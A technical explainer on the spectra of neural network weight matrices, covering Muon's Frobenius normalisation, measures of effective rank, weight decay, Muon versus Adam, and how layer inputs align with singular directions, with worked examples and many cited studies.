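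One family of older training methods makes the Frobenius norm of each update a fixed fraction of the Frobenius norm of the weights. If the fraction is 1%, the update to D has a Frobenius norm of 0.32, and if that update is nearly rank one, it changes the layer's output on the input it was computed from by about 32%. At a width of 100,000, the same 1% gives an update of norm 3.2 and a change of about 320%. Yang and colleagues trace the error to an assumption that weights and updates have similarly shaped spectra. Their correction divides the permitted update size by the square root of the smaller of m and n.

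### Frobenius normalisation in Muon

Muon is a training algorithm that changes the singular values of the update. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) reports that the developers of the language models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used it. Muon keeps a momentum matrix, which is a running sum of recent gradients that gives older ones less weight. It is designed to replace every singular value of that matrix with 1 and leave the singular vectors unchanged, so that the step is equally large in every direction present in those gradients.

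A full decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications:

1. Divide the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm. Call the result X.
2. Replace X by aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with fixed numbers a, b and c.
3. Repeat step 2, usually five times in all.

Step 2 leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns each singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵. With suitable coefficients, repeated steps push values between 0 and 1 towards 1. Step 1 divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm to bring every singular value into that range. This always works because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, and it takes little computation.

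Small singular values are the problem, because near zero the cubic and fifth-power terms are negligible and each iteration multiplies a value by only a, the coefficient of x. For the polynomial 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, which Magakyan and colleagues work through, five iterations multiply a small value by at most 2⁵ = 32. A singular value that starts above 0.05 ends close to 1, but one that starts at 0.003 or below ends at 0.1 or below, so its direction gets at most a tenth of the intended step.

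Dividing by the Frobenius norm can produce small starting values in two ways. If the singular values are all similar, the norm is much larger than any of them. Dividing A by 31.6 puts all its values at 0.032, and Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2025) note in *Turbo-Muon* that the division often leaves even the largest value far below 1. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, it dominates the norm, and the division pushes all the others towards zero. Dividing by the operator norm wouldn't help in the second case, because the two norms are nearly equal.

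Magakyan and colleagues found the second pattern when they tracked momentum matrices in GPT-2-style language models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, every matrix they examined had one singular value well above the rest, often by a factor of ten or more, and the rest were mostly near zero. The spectra settled after a short initial period. The median normalised value was about 0.005 in an attention matrix three quarters of the way through the largest model's layers, and about 0.001 in one from the final layer, which is below the 0.003 threshold.

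As models grow, these values fall, and in most layers the median shrinks roughly like the number of parameters to the power −0.25. Width alone explains most of this decline. The squares of the n normalised values must sum to 1, so if the shape of the spectrum stayed the same, every value would shrink like 1/√n. Between the smallest and largest models the width rose 5-fold and the parameter count 36-fold, which would give an exponent of about −0.22. In some final layers the exponent was as steep as −0.96, so the spectrum there must also become more uneven.

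How much this matters depends on the coefficients and on how many directions need correcting. Muon commonly uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Five steps with these coefficients multiply small values by up to about 485, which lowers the threshold from 0.003 to about 0.0002. They are less accurate for large values, and one more step turns a value of 1 into 0.70. DeepSeek-V4 uses eight such steps and then two with the gentler polynomial, which bring the values back close to 1. Magakyan and colleagues extrapolate to a model with 300 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of the largest they measured. They predict a median of 0.0014 for the earlier attention matrix, which five well-tuned steps can handle, and 0.00005 for the final one, which is too small for those steps.

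Magakyan and colleagues also trained models with exact updates restricted to a fraction of the singular directions. Keeping the top half made little difference. Training was 10–20% less data-efficient with only the top quarter, and about 50% less with only the top tenth. Muon can therefore miss some of its smallest directions without much loss, but not most of them.

One can also remove the outlier before dividing by the Frobenius norm. *Spectral Deflation for Factorization-Free Matrix Filtering in Muon and Semidefinite Programming* (Sun, Kang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with the singular values 10, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their Frobenius norm is 10.06, so the division puts the smallest at 0.01, and five steps of a standard polynomial raise it only to 0.23. Without the 10, the norm is 1.14, the smallest value starts at 0.088, and five steps raise it to 0.988. Deflated Muon estimates the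 few largest singular values and their directions, subtracts them, normalises what is left, and puts the removed directions back at a value close to 1.

Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on a billion tokens with both versions. The final validation loss, which measures prediction errors on unseen text, fell from 3.379 to 3.357. The improvement is small, but it held in a run ten times as long and when they compared the methods by training time. Boissin and colleagues instead rescale each column separately before the iteration. This removes the need for one of the five steps and cuts training time by about 3% on several benchmarks, though the iteration then approaches a slightly different matrix from Muon's target.

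Frobenius normalisation can change which solution training ends at. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, studied linear classifiers on data that some classifier separates perfectly. The loss then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the solution is the direction in which they grow. Among the matrices that give every example a score of at least 1 for its correct class, gradient descent converges to the direction of the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, and exact Muon to the direction of the one with the smallest operator norm. If the only example is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the first matrix has singular values 0.4 and 0.2, and the second has two singular values of 1/3.

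Wu and colleagues prove that Muon, as implemented in practice, ends up with the same solution as gradient descent. Implementations divide the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus 10⁻⁷, a constant that prevents division by zero. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient becomes much smaller than this constant, so its singular values remain small after the division. The polynomial multiplies such small values by a fixed number, so the update becomes a multiple of the ordinary gradient. Large language models probably never reach this point, because their loss stays well above zero and their gradients stay far larger than 10⁻⁷.

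## Numbers that describe the shape of the spectrum

The operator norm and the Frobenius norm limit each other. The square of the largest singular value is one of the terms that add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the operator norm can't exceed the Frobenius norm. No other term in the sum is larger, so a matrix with r singular values satisfies

operator norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ √r × operator norm

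For a 1000 by 1000 matrix with a Frobenius norm of 31.6, the operator norm can therefore lie anywhere between 1 and 31.6. It is 1 when all the singular values are equal, as in matrix A, and 31.6 when only one of them is nonzero.

A matrix's position in this range depends on the shape of its spectrum, meaning the relative sizes of its singular values. Multiplying W by 3 triples both norms but leaves the shape unchanged. Researchers use at least half a dozen numbers to describe the shape, and two of them can differ by a factor of several hundred on the same matrix.

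### Stable rank

The simplest shape number combines the two norms:

stable rank = (Frobenius norm)² / (operator norm)²

The stable rank is the number of directions, all as strong as the matrix's strongest one, that would produce the same Frobenius norm. It ranges from 1, for a matrix with a single nonzero singular value, up to the number of singular values. It is 1000 for A, 250 for D, and 2.5 for both B and C.

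Dividing the stable rank by the input dimension gives the ratio of the mean squared gain over all input directions to the largest squared gain. For B, this ratio is 1/400.

The exact rank of a matrix counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small, so it is nearly useless for trained weights. Stable rank hardly changes when tiny values appear or disappear, which is why *NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses it. The paper divides stable rank by the smaller of m and n, so that layers of different sizes are comparable and the maximum is 1.

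A random matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at least n, has a normalised stable rank of about 1/(1 + √(n/m))², which is 0.25 for a square matrix and 0.44 for one with four times as many rows as columns. This value is a better reference point than 1 for a trained matrix, because a score well below 1 doesn't by itself mean that training has concentrated the weights in a few directions.

B and C share both norms and therefore the stable rank. A stable rank of 2.5 describes C well, since C has only three nonzero singular values, but not B, which has a thousand. Stable rank depends only on the largest singular value and the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't show how the rest of that sum is spread out.

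### Counting directions by their shares

Other measures start from each direction's share of the total:

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For inputs spread evenly over all directions, pᵢ is the fraction of the average squared output that lies along uᵢ. B has one share of 0.4 and 999 shares of 0.0006. The stable rank is 1/p₁, so it uses the largest share alone. The participation ratio and the entropy effective rank use all of them:

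participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

entropy effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, both formulas give k. They differ in how much weight they give to small shares. The participation ratio squares the shares, so small ones contribute very little. B's largest share contributes 0.16 to the sum of squares and the other 999 together contribute 0.0004, so the ratio is about 6. In the entropy, those 999 shares contribute 4.45 of a total of 4.82, and the effective rank is about 124.

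All these counts belong to one family, (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q)), in which a larger q gives more weight to the large shares. The exact rank is the value at q = 0, the entropy effective rank is the limit as q approaches 1, the participation ratio is the value at q = 2, and the stable rank is the limit as q goes to infinity. The stable rank is therefore at most the participation ratio, which is at most the entropy effective rank.

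Some papers compute the shares from the unsquared singular values. B's top direction then has a share of only 20/794, or 2.5%, and the entropy effective rank rises to 944. The table compares these measures with the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Participation ratio | 1000 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 500 |
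| Entropy effective rank, squared values | 1000 | 124 | 2.9 | 607 |
| Entropy effective rank, raw values | 1000 | 944 | 3.0 | 805 |
| Condition number | 1 | 26 | infinite | several thousand |

The four counts are equal for A and nearly equal for C, but they range from 2.5 to 944 for B. They differ most for matrices with a few large singular values and many small ones, a common pattern in trained layers.

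The condition number separates B from C, but it depends only on the largest and smallest singular values. D has a condition number in the thousands because its smallest singular value is close to zero, although its gain on almost every input is close to 1.

Threshold rank counts the singular values above a fixed cutoff, and the count can depend heavily on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers B's count from 1000 to 1. Unlike the other measures, threshold rank also changes when the whole matrix is rescaled.

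The quantile ratio divides the 75th percentile of the squared singular values by the 25th. Extreme values don't affect it, so it is 1 for both A and B. It is about 10 for D. The spectral gap depends only on the two largest singular values. It is large for B and zero for C, whose two largest values are both 20.

### The same name for different formulas

Several papers use "effective rank" for different quantities. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the exponential of the entropy, computed from the squared singular values. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) also uses the exponential of the entropy, but computes it from the unsquared values. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) uses the participation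 ratio of the unsquared values, which would be 631 for B.

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, take the entropy of the raw values, without exponentiating it, and divide it by the rank. Their paper and the one by Wang and colleagues both cite a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli as the source of their formulas.

Dividing an entropy by the rank makes layers of different sizes hard to compare. A matrix with n equal singular values has an entropy of ln n, so its score is ln n / n, which is 0.046 for n = 100 and 0.0069 for n = 1000, although both spectra are perfectly even. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the blocks in their plot for an image classifier come from differences in layer size. The score still works for following one matrix through training, which is how they mostly use it.

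### Weight decay

Weight decay is a standard training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In its simplest form, it is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the squared Frobenius norm to the loss. As Beneventano and colleagues point out, this shrinking by itself doesn't change the shape of the spectrum, because multiplying W by 0.999 multiplies every singular value by 0.999.

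The shape changes because the gradient of the loss opposes the shrinkage only in directions that help the network's predictions. Suppose that in matrix B the gradient holds the singular value of 20 in place while the 999 small ones halve. The Frobenius norm falls from 31.6 to 23.5. The entropy effective rank falls from 124 to 12 when computed from squared singular values, but only from 944 to 866 when computed from raw ones.

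Yunis and colleagues trained an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model, each with no weight decay and with three increasing amounts. They tracked the singular values of every weight matrix. More weight decay led to lower effective rank in all four networks. With too much, all the singular values shrank towards zero.

Their choice of measure strengthens this evidence, because a single growing outlier barely lowers the entropy of the raw values, as B shows. A large fall in entropy therefore means that many singular values have shrunk relative to the rest.

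The effect on quality was less clear-cut. Yunis (2026) gives a fuller account of these experiments in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Moderate weight decay could improve performance on unseen data, and networks with very heavy weight decay still worked at a much lower rank, but performance collapsed when the rank became too low. Yunis suggests that the lowest workable rank depends on the task, since a language model may have to memorise many rare words while a classifier with ten classes doesn't.

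These experiments can't separate the effect of lower rank from that of smaller weights, because weight decay reduces both. One of the experiments on grokking comes closer.

### Grokking and random labels

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but fails on new ones until, after much more training, it quite suddenly starts to succeed on them.

Yunis and colleagues reproduced it with a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. When they trained the model on 30% of all possible examples with strong weight decay, its error on new examples and the effective rank of its weight matrices dropped at the same time. Without weight decay, neither dropped within the training time.

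Low rank was expected for modular addition, because earlier work had decoded the network's solution and found that it has low rank. Yunis therefore also used a twelve-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, where nobody has decoded the solution. Error and rank again dropped together.

To separate size from shape, Yunis and colleagues trained the modular addition network on 90% of the examples without weight decay. This network also generalised, and its effective rank fell from the start of training. However, it had a much higher Frobenius norm and a larger top singular value than the network that grokked. Both networks therefore solved the task with concentrated spectra, despite their very different norms. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that shape provides information that size doesn't, although it comes from a tiny network on an artificial task. Yunis and colleagues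 say that high-rank solutions might also generalise, and that they can't yet explain how low rank and generalisation are connected.

A large enough network can fit training images with randomly shuffled labels, but it learns nothing that applies to new images. Yunis and colleagues trained the same fully connected network on small photographs with either true or random labels. Both versions reached zero training error, but the middle layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. A likely reason is that images of the same class share features, so a few directions can serve many examples, whereas random labels require the network to treat each image separately.

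Yunis found the same pattern, though less pronounced, in a convolutional image classifier. A speech recogniser behaved similarly, but it didn't fit its random labels completely, so the comparison is less exact.

These results come from comparing networks of the same design trained with the same algorithm. Comparisons between Muon and Adam suggest that the link between low rank and good learning doesn't hold across training algorithms.

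### Weights trained with Muon and with Adam

Muon's updates have a nearly flat spectrum by design. Adam, which AdamW is based on, adjusts the step for each weight separately and doesn't treat the singular directions equally.

A flat update, meaning one whose singular values are all equal, can make the spectrum of W either more or less even. Suppose the update has the same singular vectors as W, so that it changes every singular value by the same amount. If W has singular values 3, 1 and 1, its stable rank is 1.22. Adding 1 to each gives 4, 2 and 2, which raises the stable rank to 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each instead gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers it to 1.08.

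Beneventano and colleagues use the values 3, 1 and 1 as a counterexample to the idea that Muon always evens out the spectrum. They study an idealised version of Muon on a regression problem with many exact solutions. In this setting the singular values can only shrink, each at a rate that depends on how much of its direction lies in the subspace the data don't constrain. The spectrum becomes more even only if the largest values shrink fast enough relative to the others.

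In experiments on language models, the singular values of the weight matrices are consistently more even under Muon than under Adam. Wang and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with ten random seeds per optimiser and measured the spectra with the normalised entropy, the entropy effective rank, the share of the ten largest values and the quantile ratio. Muon's spectra were more even from the start of training and varied little between seeds, while Adam's fluctuated during training and differed between seeds.

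In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) trained two models with 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam. The attention matrices had a notably higher average stable rank under Muon. The paper also analyses a regression problem with a single training example, in which Muon and a simplified Adam converge to different solutions. But both solutions have rank one, and therefore a stable rank of 1, so this problem can't explain the difference in stable rank.

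Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the weights of a 600-million-parameter model trained with Muon as "strongly low-rank". They found the same in Moonlight and Kimi K2, two much larger models also trained with Muon. In their own experiment, the stable rank of the feed-forward matrices fell sharply at the start of training under AdamW. Under Muon it stayed high for a few hundred steps, then settled somewhat above AdamW's level but still far below the maximum.

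The studies appear to conflict mostly because they use different comparisons. Wang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues compare Muon with Adam, while "strongly low-rank" describes both algorithms relative to the highest possible score, so both descriptions can fit the same matrix. Beneventano and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters under Muon and under AdamW. For one type of attention matrix, they report an effective rank of 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW. Muon's value is 2.6 times AdamW's but only 8% of the maximum of 768.

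The choice of measure also affects the size of the gap. Suppose a variant of B keeps the value of 20 and the same Frobenius norm, but its other 999 values are replaced by 100 equal values and 899 zeros. Its stable rank is still 2.5, but its entropy effective rank with squared values is 31, against 124 for B. If Muon mainly evens out the smaller singular values, its entropy effective rank will differ a lot from Adam's and its stable rank only a little. This may partly explain why Dolatabadi and colleagues found only a modest gap, but the studies also used different models and different groups of matrices, so they can't settle the question.

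Beneventano and colleagues also report the sum of the singular values, which is 655.7 for Muon and 386.0 for AdamW. Squaring each sum and dividing by the effective rank gives the squared Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius norms are about 86 and 82. The two matrices have almost the same size and differ mainly in the shape of the spectrum, meaning how many directions that size is spread over. These figures come from a single training run.

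### More even weights and better models

An even spectrum might plausibly help a language model. Suppose that a matrix stores facts, each with one input direction for its subject and one output direction for its answer. If the input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions, the matrix has one singular value per fact, equal to the strength with which it stores that fact. An even spectrum then means that the matrix stores all the facts equally strongly.

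Wang and colleagues use this model to explain Muon's advantage. At the start of training, the singular values of the gradient are roughly proportional to how often each fact appears in the data. If a fifth of the facts account for 80% of the examples, each of those facts appears 16 times as often as each of the others. One step of plain gradient descent strengthens the common facts about 16 times as much as the rare ones, whereas Muon strengthens all of them almost equally.

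In one experiment, models learned to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often in training than others. All the training algorithms learned the people who appeared often well, but Muon learned the rare ones faster and more evenly than Adam.

More even singular values didn't help in every part of the network. Wang and colleagues also applied Muon to selected matrices and used Adam for the rest. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Muon made the singular values of the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, more even too, but using it only on those matrices gave a loss of 3.89. Using it on all the other attention and feed-forward matrices, but not on these, gave 3.59.

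Beneventano and colleagues report that Muon beat AdamW on a small language model, but AdamW beat Muon on a small vision transformer, a network that classifies images. The stable rank collapsed only in the language model trained with AdamW. One interpretation is that Muon helps when a network needs many active directions that AdamW would lose, and helps little otherwise.

This reversal concerns the quality of the models, so it doesn't depend on the choice of shape measure. The evidence for it is weak. An AI system wrote the whole paper except for one section on how the work was done, and the paper doesn't describe how the vision experiment was set up. The human researchers checked the theorem statements and the experimental logs, and they call the result directional evidence, not a clean test of language against vision.

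Qu and colleagues also continued training their two models on new text, using both algorithms on each, and each model did best with the algorithm that had produced its weights. For the model trained with Muon, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) fell to 71.6% of its original value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. For the model trained with Adam, it fell to 71.9% with Muon and 71.0% with Adam. Qu and colleagues suspect that switching algorithms disturbs the structure of the existing weights, but they didn't test whether the difference in stable rank causes the worse results.

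### Predicting quality from size and shape

A number computed from the weights needs no test data, so it would be very useful if it predicted how well a model performs on real tasks. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) examined whether such numbers do so for models trained with methods that save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to a limited number of directions. They compared five of these methods with ordinary training at three model sizes, up to 350 million parameters.

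The measurements included the entropy effective rank, stable rank, spectral gap and threshold rank, as well as how steeply the loss rises when the weights change and how similar the networks' internal signals are.

Shivagunde and colleagues then fitted a linear formula that predicts the average score on eleven language tasks from the validation loss and eight of the other measurements. To test it, they left out one model size or one training method at a time and predicted the scores of the omitted models. The formula predicted these scores better than validation loss alone did. Not all eight measurements describe the shape of the spectrum, so the improvement doesn't show how much the spectrum contributed.

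The same study shows that the operator norm alone may be a poor guide to how sensitive the loss is to changes along the top singular direction. A method called Fira produced weight matrices with a largest singular value of up to about 40, against roughly 4 to 7 under ordinary training. Changing Fira's weights along the top direction, in proportion to the singular value, hardly affected the loss. GaLore, another of the five methods, had a largest singular value of only about 3, but the loss rose steeply when its weights changed along the top direction.

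The Frobenius norm can also rise across a network's layers while the effective rank falls. Garbers and Oh examined eleven published GPT-2-type models, in languages including English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. They focused on the two matrices in each layer that write the results of attention and the feed-forward step back into the vector that passes through the network. The Frobenius norms of these matrices rose almost linearly with depth, while their entropy effective rank dropped in the last few layers, where the weights were larger and concentrated in fewer directions.

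Garbers and Oh asked whether a new model would learn better if its random starting weights already had these typical sizes and shapes. They trained models with different starting weights on six billion tokens. Standard random weights gave a validation perplexity of 21.68. Weights that imitated only the typical sizes gave 22.06, and those that imitated both sizes and shapes gave 22.24. Also adjusting the overall scale gave 21.93.

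None of the imitations beat the standard start, though each figure comes from one training run, so small differences may be noise. Copying most of the actual weights of a Chinese model, including their singular vectors, gave 21.68, the same as the standard start, even though the new model was learning English.

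## Which directions the real inputs occupy

The inputs to a layer in a trained network usually vary strongly along some directions and hardly at all along others, so the layer's gain on them depends on how those directions line up with its right singular vectors. Such inputs usually match neither the worst case that the operator norm describes nor the even spread assumed in the RMS gain.

### Weighting the singular values by the data

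The squared gain on a single input is a weighted average of the squared singular values, and the input's direction sets the weights. Averaging over all the inputs a layer receives, with each input counted in proportion to its squared length, gives

mean |Wx|² / mean |x|² = e₁σ₁² + e₂σ₂² + …

Here eᵢ is the share of the input energy that lies along vᵢ, where energy means squared length summed over all the inputs. The shares add up to one if we include any directions that the layer maps to zero. The square root of the left-hand side is the layer's gain on its data, or data gain.

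If every input points along v₁, e₁ is 1 and the data gain equals the operator norm. If the energy is spread evenly, every eᵢ is 1/n and the data gain equals the RMS gain. For real inputs, the data gain can fall anywhere between the smallest gain of the matrix and the operator norm, including below the RMS gain.

The lengths of x and Wx over a batch of real inputs are enough to compute the data gain, but finding which directions are responsible for it also requires the right singular vectors vᵢ. Each share eᵢ equals vᵢᵀMvᵢ divided by the mean squared input length, where M is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. The activation covariance is the same average with the mean input subtracted from every x, so it leaves out the mean's contribution to the energy, which can be a large part of the total when all the inputs have a common component.

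Suppose a share p of the energy lies along v₁ and the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. The squared data gain is then

p × σ₁² + (1 − p) × (F² − σ₁²) / (n − 1)

where F is the Frobenius norm. For matrix B this is about 400p + 0.6(1 − p). The table gives the data gain of all four example matrices.

| Share of energy along v₁ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 1.00 |
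| 0.1% (an even spread) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1.14 |
| 100% | 1 | 20 | 20 | about 2 |

The spectrum is the same in every row of a column, yet B's data gain varies by a factor of 26. A small amount of energy along v₁ is enough to raise the gain. An input with 1% of its energy along v₁ is nearly perpendicular to v₁, at an angle of 84 degrees, and its gain is still twice the RMS gain.

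B and C have identical columns because the formula contains only p and the two norms. Their results differ when the remaining energy is spread unevenly, because C, unlike B, maps some inputs to zero.

### Signal and noise

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, used the same comparison to measure how well a layer favours its real inputs over noise. They add Gaussian noise to an input x, with a standard deviation of |x| in every entry. The noise has no preferred direction, so the mean squared change in the output is F²|x|². Dividing by the squared length of the noiseless output gives the noise sensitivity, which simplifies to

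noise sensitivity = F² / gain²

For B, this is 1000 when the input has a gain of 1 and 2.5 when the input lies along v₁. The lowest possible value is the stable rank. A layer with a low stable rank can therefore pass on its signal much more strongly than noise, but only for inputs along the top directions.

Arora and colleagues then defined a layer's cushion as the smallest value of gain/F over the training inputs. In the image classifier VGG-19, training raised the cushion greatly, above all in the later layers, which hold most of the parameters. They also trained two copies of a smaller classifier, one on true labels and one on shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the copy trained on true labels had larger cushions. It classified 77% of new images correctly, compared with 10% for the other copy, which is no better than chance.

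For a typical input, the squared ratio gain²/F² is the sum of eᵢpᵢ, where eᵢ is the share of input energy in direction i and pᵢ is that direction's share of the squared singular values. If the energy is spread evenly over the n directions, this sum is 1/n for every spectrum. A more concentrated spectrum therefore raises the typical ratio only if the inputs also line up with the directions that have large singular values. How far alignment can raise the ratio depends on the spectrum, so the cushion depends on both.

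Arora and colleagues also used the cushion to get a better estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses. They found that their estimate was many orders of magnitude lower than earlier ones, which multiplied the norms of the layers, though they ignored factors for depth and logarithms of the width in all the estimates.

### Alignment and the width of a layer

Alignment between the rows of W and the input matters more as layers widen. Each output of a layer is the inner product of one row with the input, a sum of n products, where n is the input width. When the entries of both vectors have a size of about 1, the sum depends on how the vectors are aligned. If they are unrelated, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √n. If they point the same way, the products are all positive and the sum is about n. At a width of 1000, these sums are about 32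 and 1000.

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, worked out what this implies for learning rates. Random starting weights are unrelated to the data, so a layer's first outputs follow the √n rule. The updates depend on the data, because the gradient from a single example points along that example's input to the layer. Later outputs can therefore grow as fast as n, and the learning rate must shrink to compensate. For a hidden layer with standard initialisation and the Adam optimiser, the largest stable rate falls like 1/n if the updates are fully aligned with the inputs and like 1/√n if they are not. Widening a layer from 128 to 16,384, the range of their experiments, would cut the rate 128-fold with full alignment and about 11-fold without it.

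To find out which case applies, Everett and colleagues defined the log alignment ratio. In the terms used here, it is

log alignment ratio = 1/2 + logₙ(gain / RMS gain)

where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The ratio is 0.5 if the layer amplifies its input no more than a random direction. For B it is 0.5, 0.61, 0.77 and 0.93 when the share of energy along v₁ is 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. It can't exceed 1 − ½ logₙ(stable rank), which is 0.6 for D and 0.5 for A. A low ratio can therefore mean that the inputs miss the top directions, or that the matrix has no dominant directions to hit.

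Everett and colleagues tracked the ratio through training in transformer language models. In a model with 1.9 billion parameters and a width of 4096, trained with Adam, the ratio started at 0.5 in every layer and then rose. It peaked highest in the last layer, which turns the final hidden vector into scores for each token. The peak there was above 0.9 under the μP scaling rules and a related scheme, and between 0.7 and 0.8 under standard initialisation. In the feed-forward layers, the ratio never exceeded 0.8. For a layer with 4096 inputs, ratios of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to gains of about 5, 12 and 28 times the RMS gain, so even the moderate values make the Frobenius norm a poor guide to real amplification. With plain gradient descent, the measurements were too unstable to interpret.

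The ratios were similar at three model sizes. Because the ratio is an exponent, a constant ratio means that the gap between the data gain and the RMS gain grows with layer width. At a ratio of 0.8, a layer four times as wide has a gap about 1.5 times as large.

These measurements treat W as a whole, which obscures the effect of learning. The earlier example adds a rank-one update of strength 1, aligned with an input h, to the matrix D. The update has a log alignment ratio of 1, but the ratio for the sum is only 0.55, because D supplies nearly all of the Frobenius norm while supplying only half of the squared output.

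For this reason, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, measured the accumulated updates separately from the starting weights. They also normalised by the updates' operator norm rather than their Frobenius norm, which grows as the updates spread over more directions. Their measure is 1 when an input lies entirely along the updates' top direction.

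Haas and colleagues wanted to explain why the best learning rate for standard networks often falls only as 1/√n with width n, when theory predicts 1/n. Weaker alignment in wider networks would have explained the difference. In transformers trained with AdamW, however, alignment fell during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2000 batches. They concluded that alignment doesn't explain the slow decline, and attribute it instead to the cross-entropy loss, under which training can stay stable even when the network's output scores grow very large.

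The two sets of results are compatible, because a moderate ratio for the whole matrix can hide strongly aligned updates. Everett and colleagues' own learning-rate experiments are consistent with this, since the best combination they tried for Adam used standard initialisation with hidden-layer and last-layer rates that fall as 1/n, the rule for fully aligned updates. However, Haas and colleagues used only 2000 batches, compared with 50,000 training steps in those experiments, so alignment could still come to depend on width later in training.

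Boopathy and Fiete (2022), in *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop*, proved a result about the weight change ΔW in networks that learn lazily. In the limit of infinite width, ΔWᵀΔW is proportional to a correlation matrix of the layer's inputs, which gives more weight to inputs on which the network makes larger errors. The inputs and errors alone therefore determine the right singular vectors of ΔW and the relative sizes of its singular values.

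Boopathy and Fiete tested this on convolutional image classifiers with between 8 and 512 filters per layer. They scored the similarity of the two matrices, with 1 for a perfect match. The score rose with width, was generally lower in later layers, and declined slowly during training. Randomly permuting the trained weights gave low scores, so the measure alone does not explain the similarity. The theorem does not cover networks whose internal representations change substantially.

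### Overlap in trained language models

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for alignment between weights and inputs across the entire singular value spectrum of published language models. They ran text through BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama (8 billion), and computed the activation covariance of the inputs to each weight matrix. The eigenvectors of the covariance are the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. For each right singular vector of the weights, they recorded the largest cosine with any of these eigenvectors, which they call the overlap. Two unrelated sets of directions in 768 dimensions would give an overlap of about 0.1.

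In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, which expands a vector of 768 numbers into a longer one, some singular values lay above the Marchenko–Pastur range and others below it. The overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends and was much lower in the bulk. In the tenth block of Pythia and Llama, the attention query, key and value matrices had large outliers with high overlap. The singular values of the matrices that write out the result of attention stayed within the Marchenko–Pastur range and had almost no overlap. There were exceptions, such as the output matrix in Pythia's fifteenth block, whose largest singular values showed overlap.

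Pythia's developers saved copies of the model during training, so Staats and colleagues could follow the overlap over time. There was none at the start. After 1000 updates, the top directions of every type of matrix already overlapped with the inputs. The attention-output matrix later lost its overlap, while the query, key and value matrices gained more. Overlap at the smallest singular values appeared only late in training.

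A simple rule may help explain why outliers and overlap occur together, and why they occur at both ends. A small update changes a singular value by approximately uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) uses this rule for the operator norm, in work on alignment as a warning of training failure. For a gradient step on a single example, where ΔW = −ηghᵀ, the rule becomes

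change in σᵢ ≈ −η (uᵢ·g)(vᵢ·h)

If the input h has no component along vᵢ, the singular value does not change to first order. If inputs often lie along vᵢ, it can rise or fall a lot, depending on the sign of uᵢ·g. The singular values for directions that inputs rarely occupy would then stay in the bulk, while those for heavily used directions could move above or below it. This rule applies to singular values that are well separated from their neighbours, and the singular vectors also rotate during training, so this is only part of the explanation.

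The overlap measures whether a singular vector matches some direction in which the inputs vary, but unlike the energy share eᵢ, it ignores how much they vary along it. A perfect match with a direction of tiny variance barely affects the data gain. The overlap is low in the bulk partly because the singular values there lie close together. Small changes to the weights therefore rotate their singular vectors a lot, and individual vectors would match no particular input direction even if the inputs occupied the bulk as a whole.

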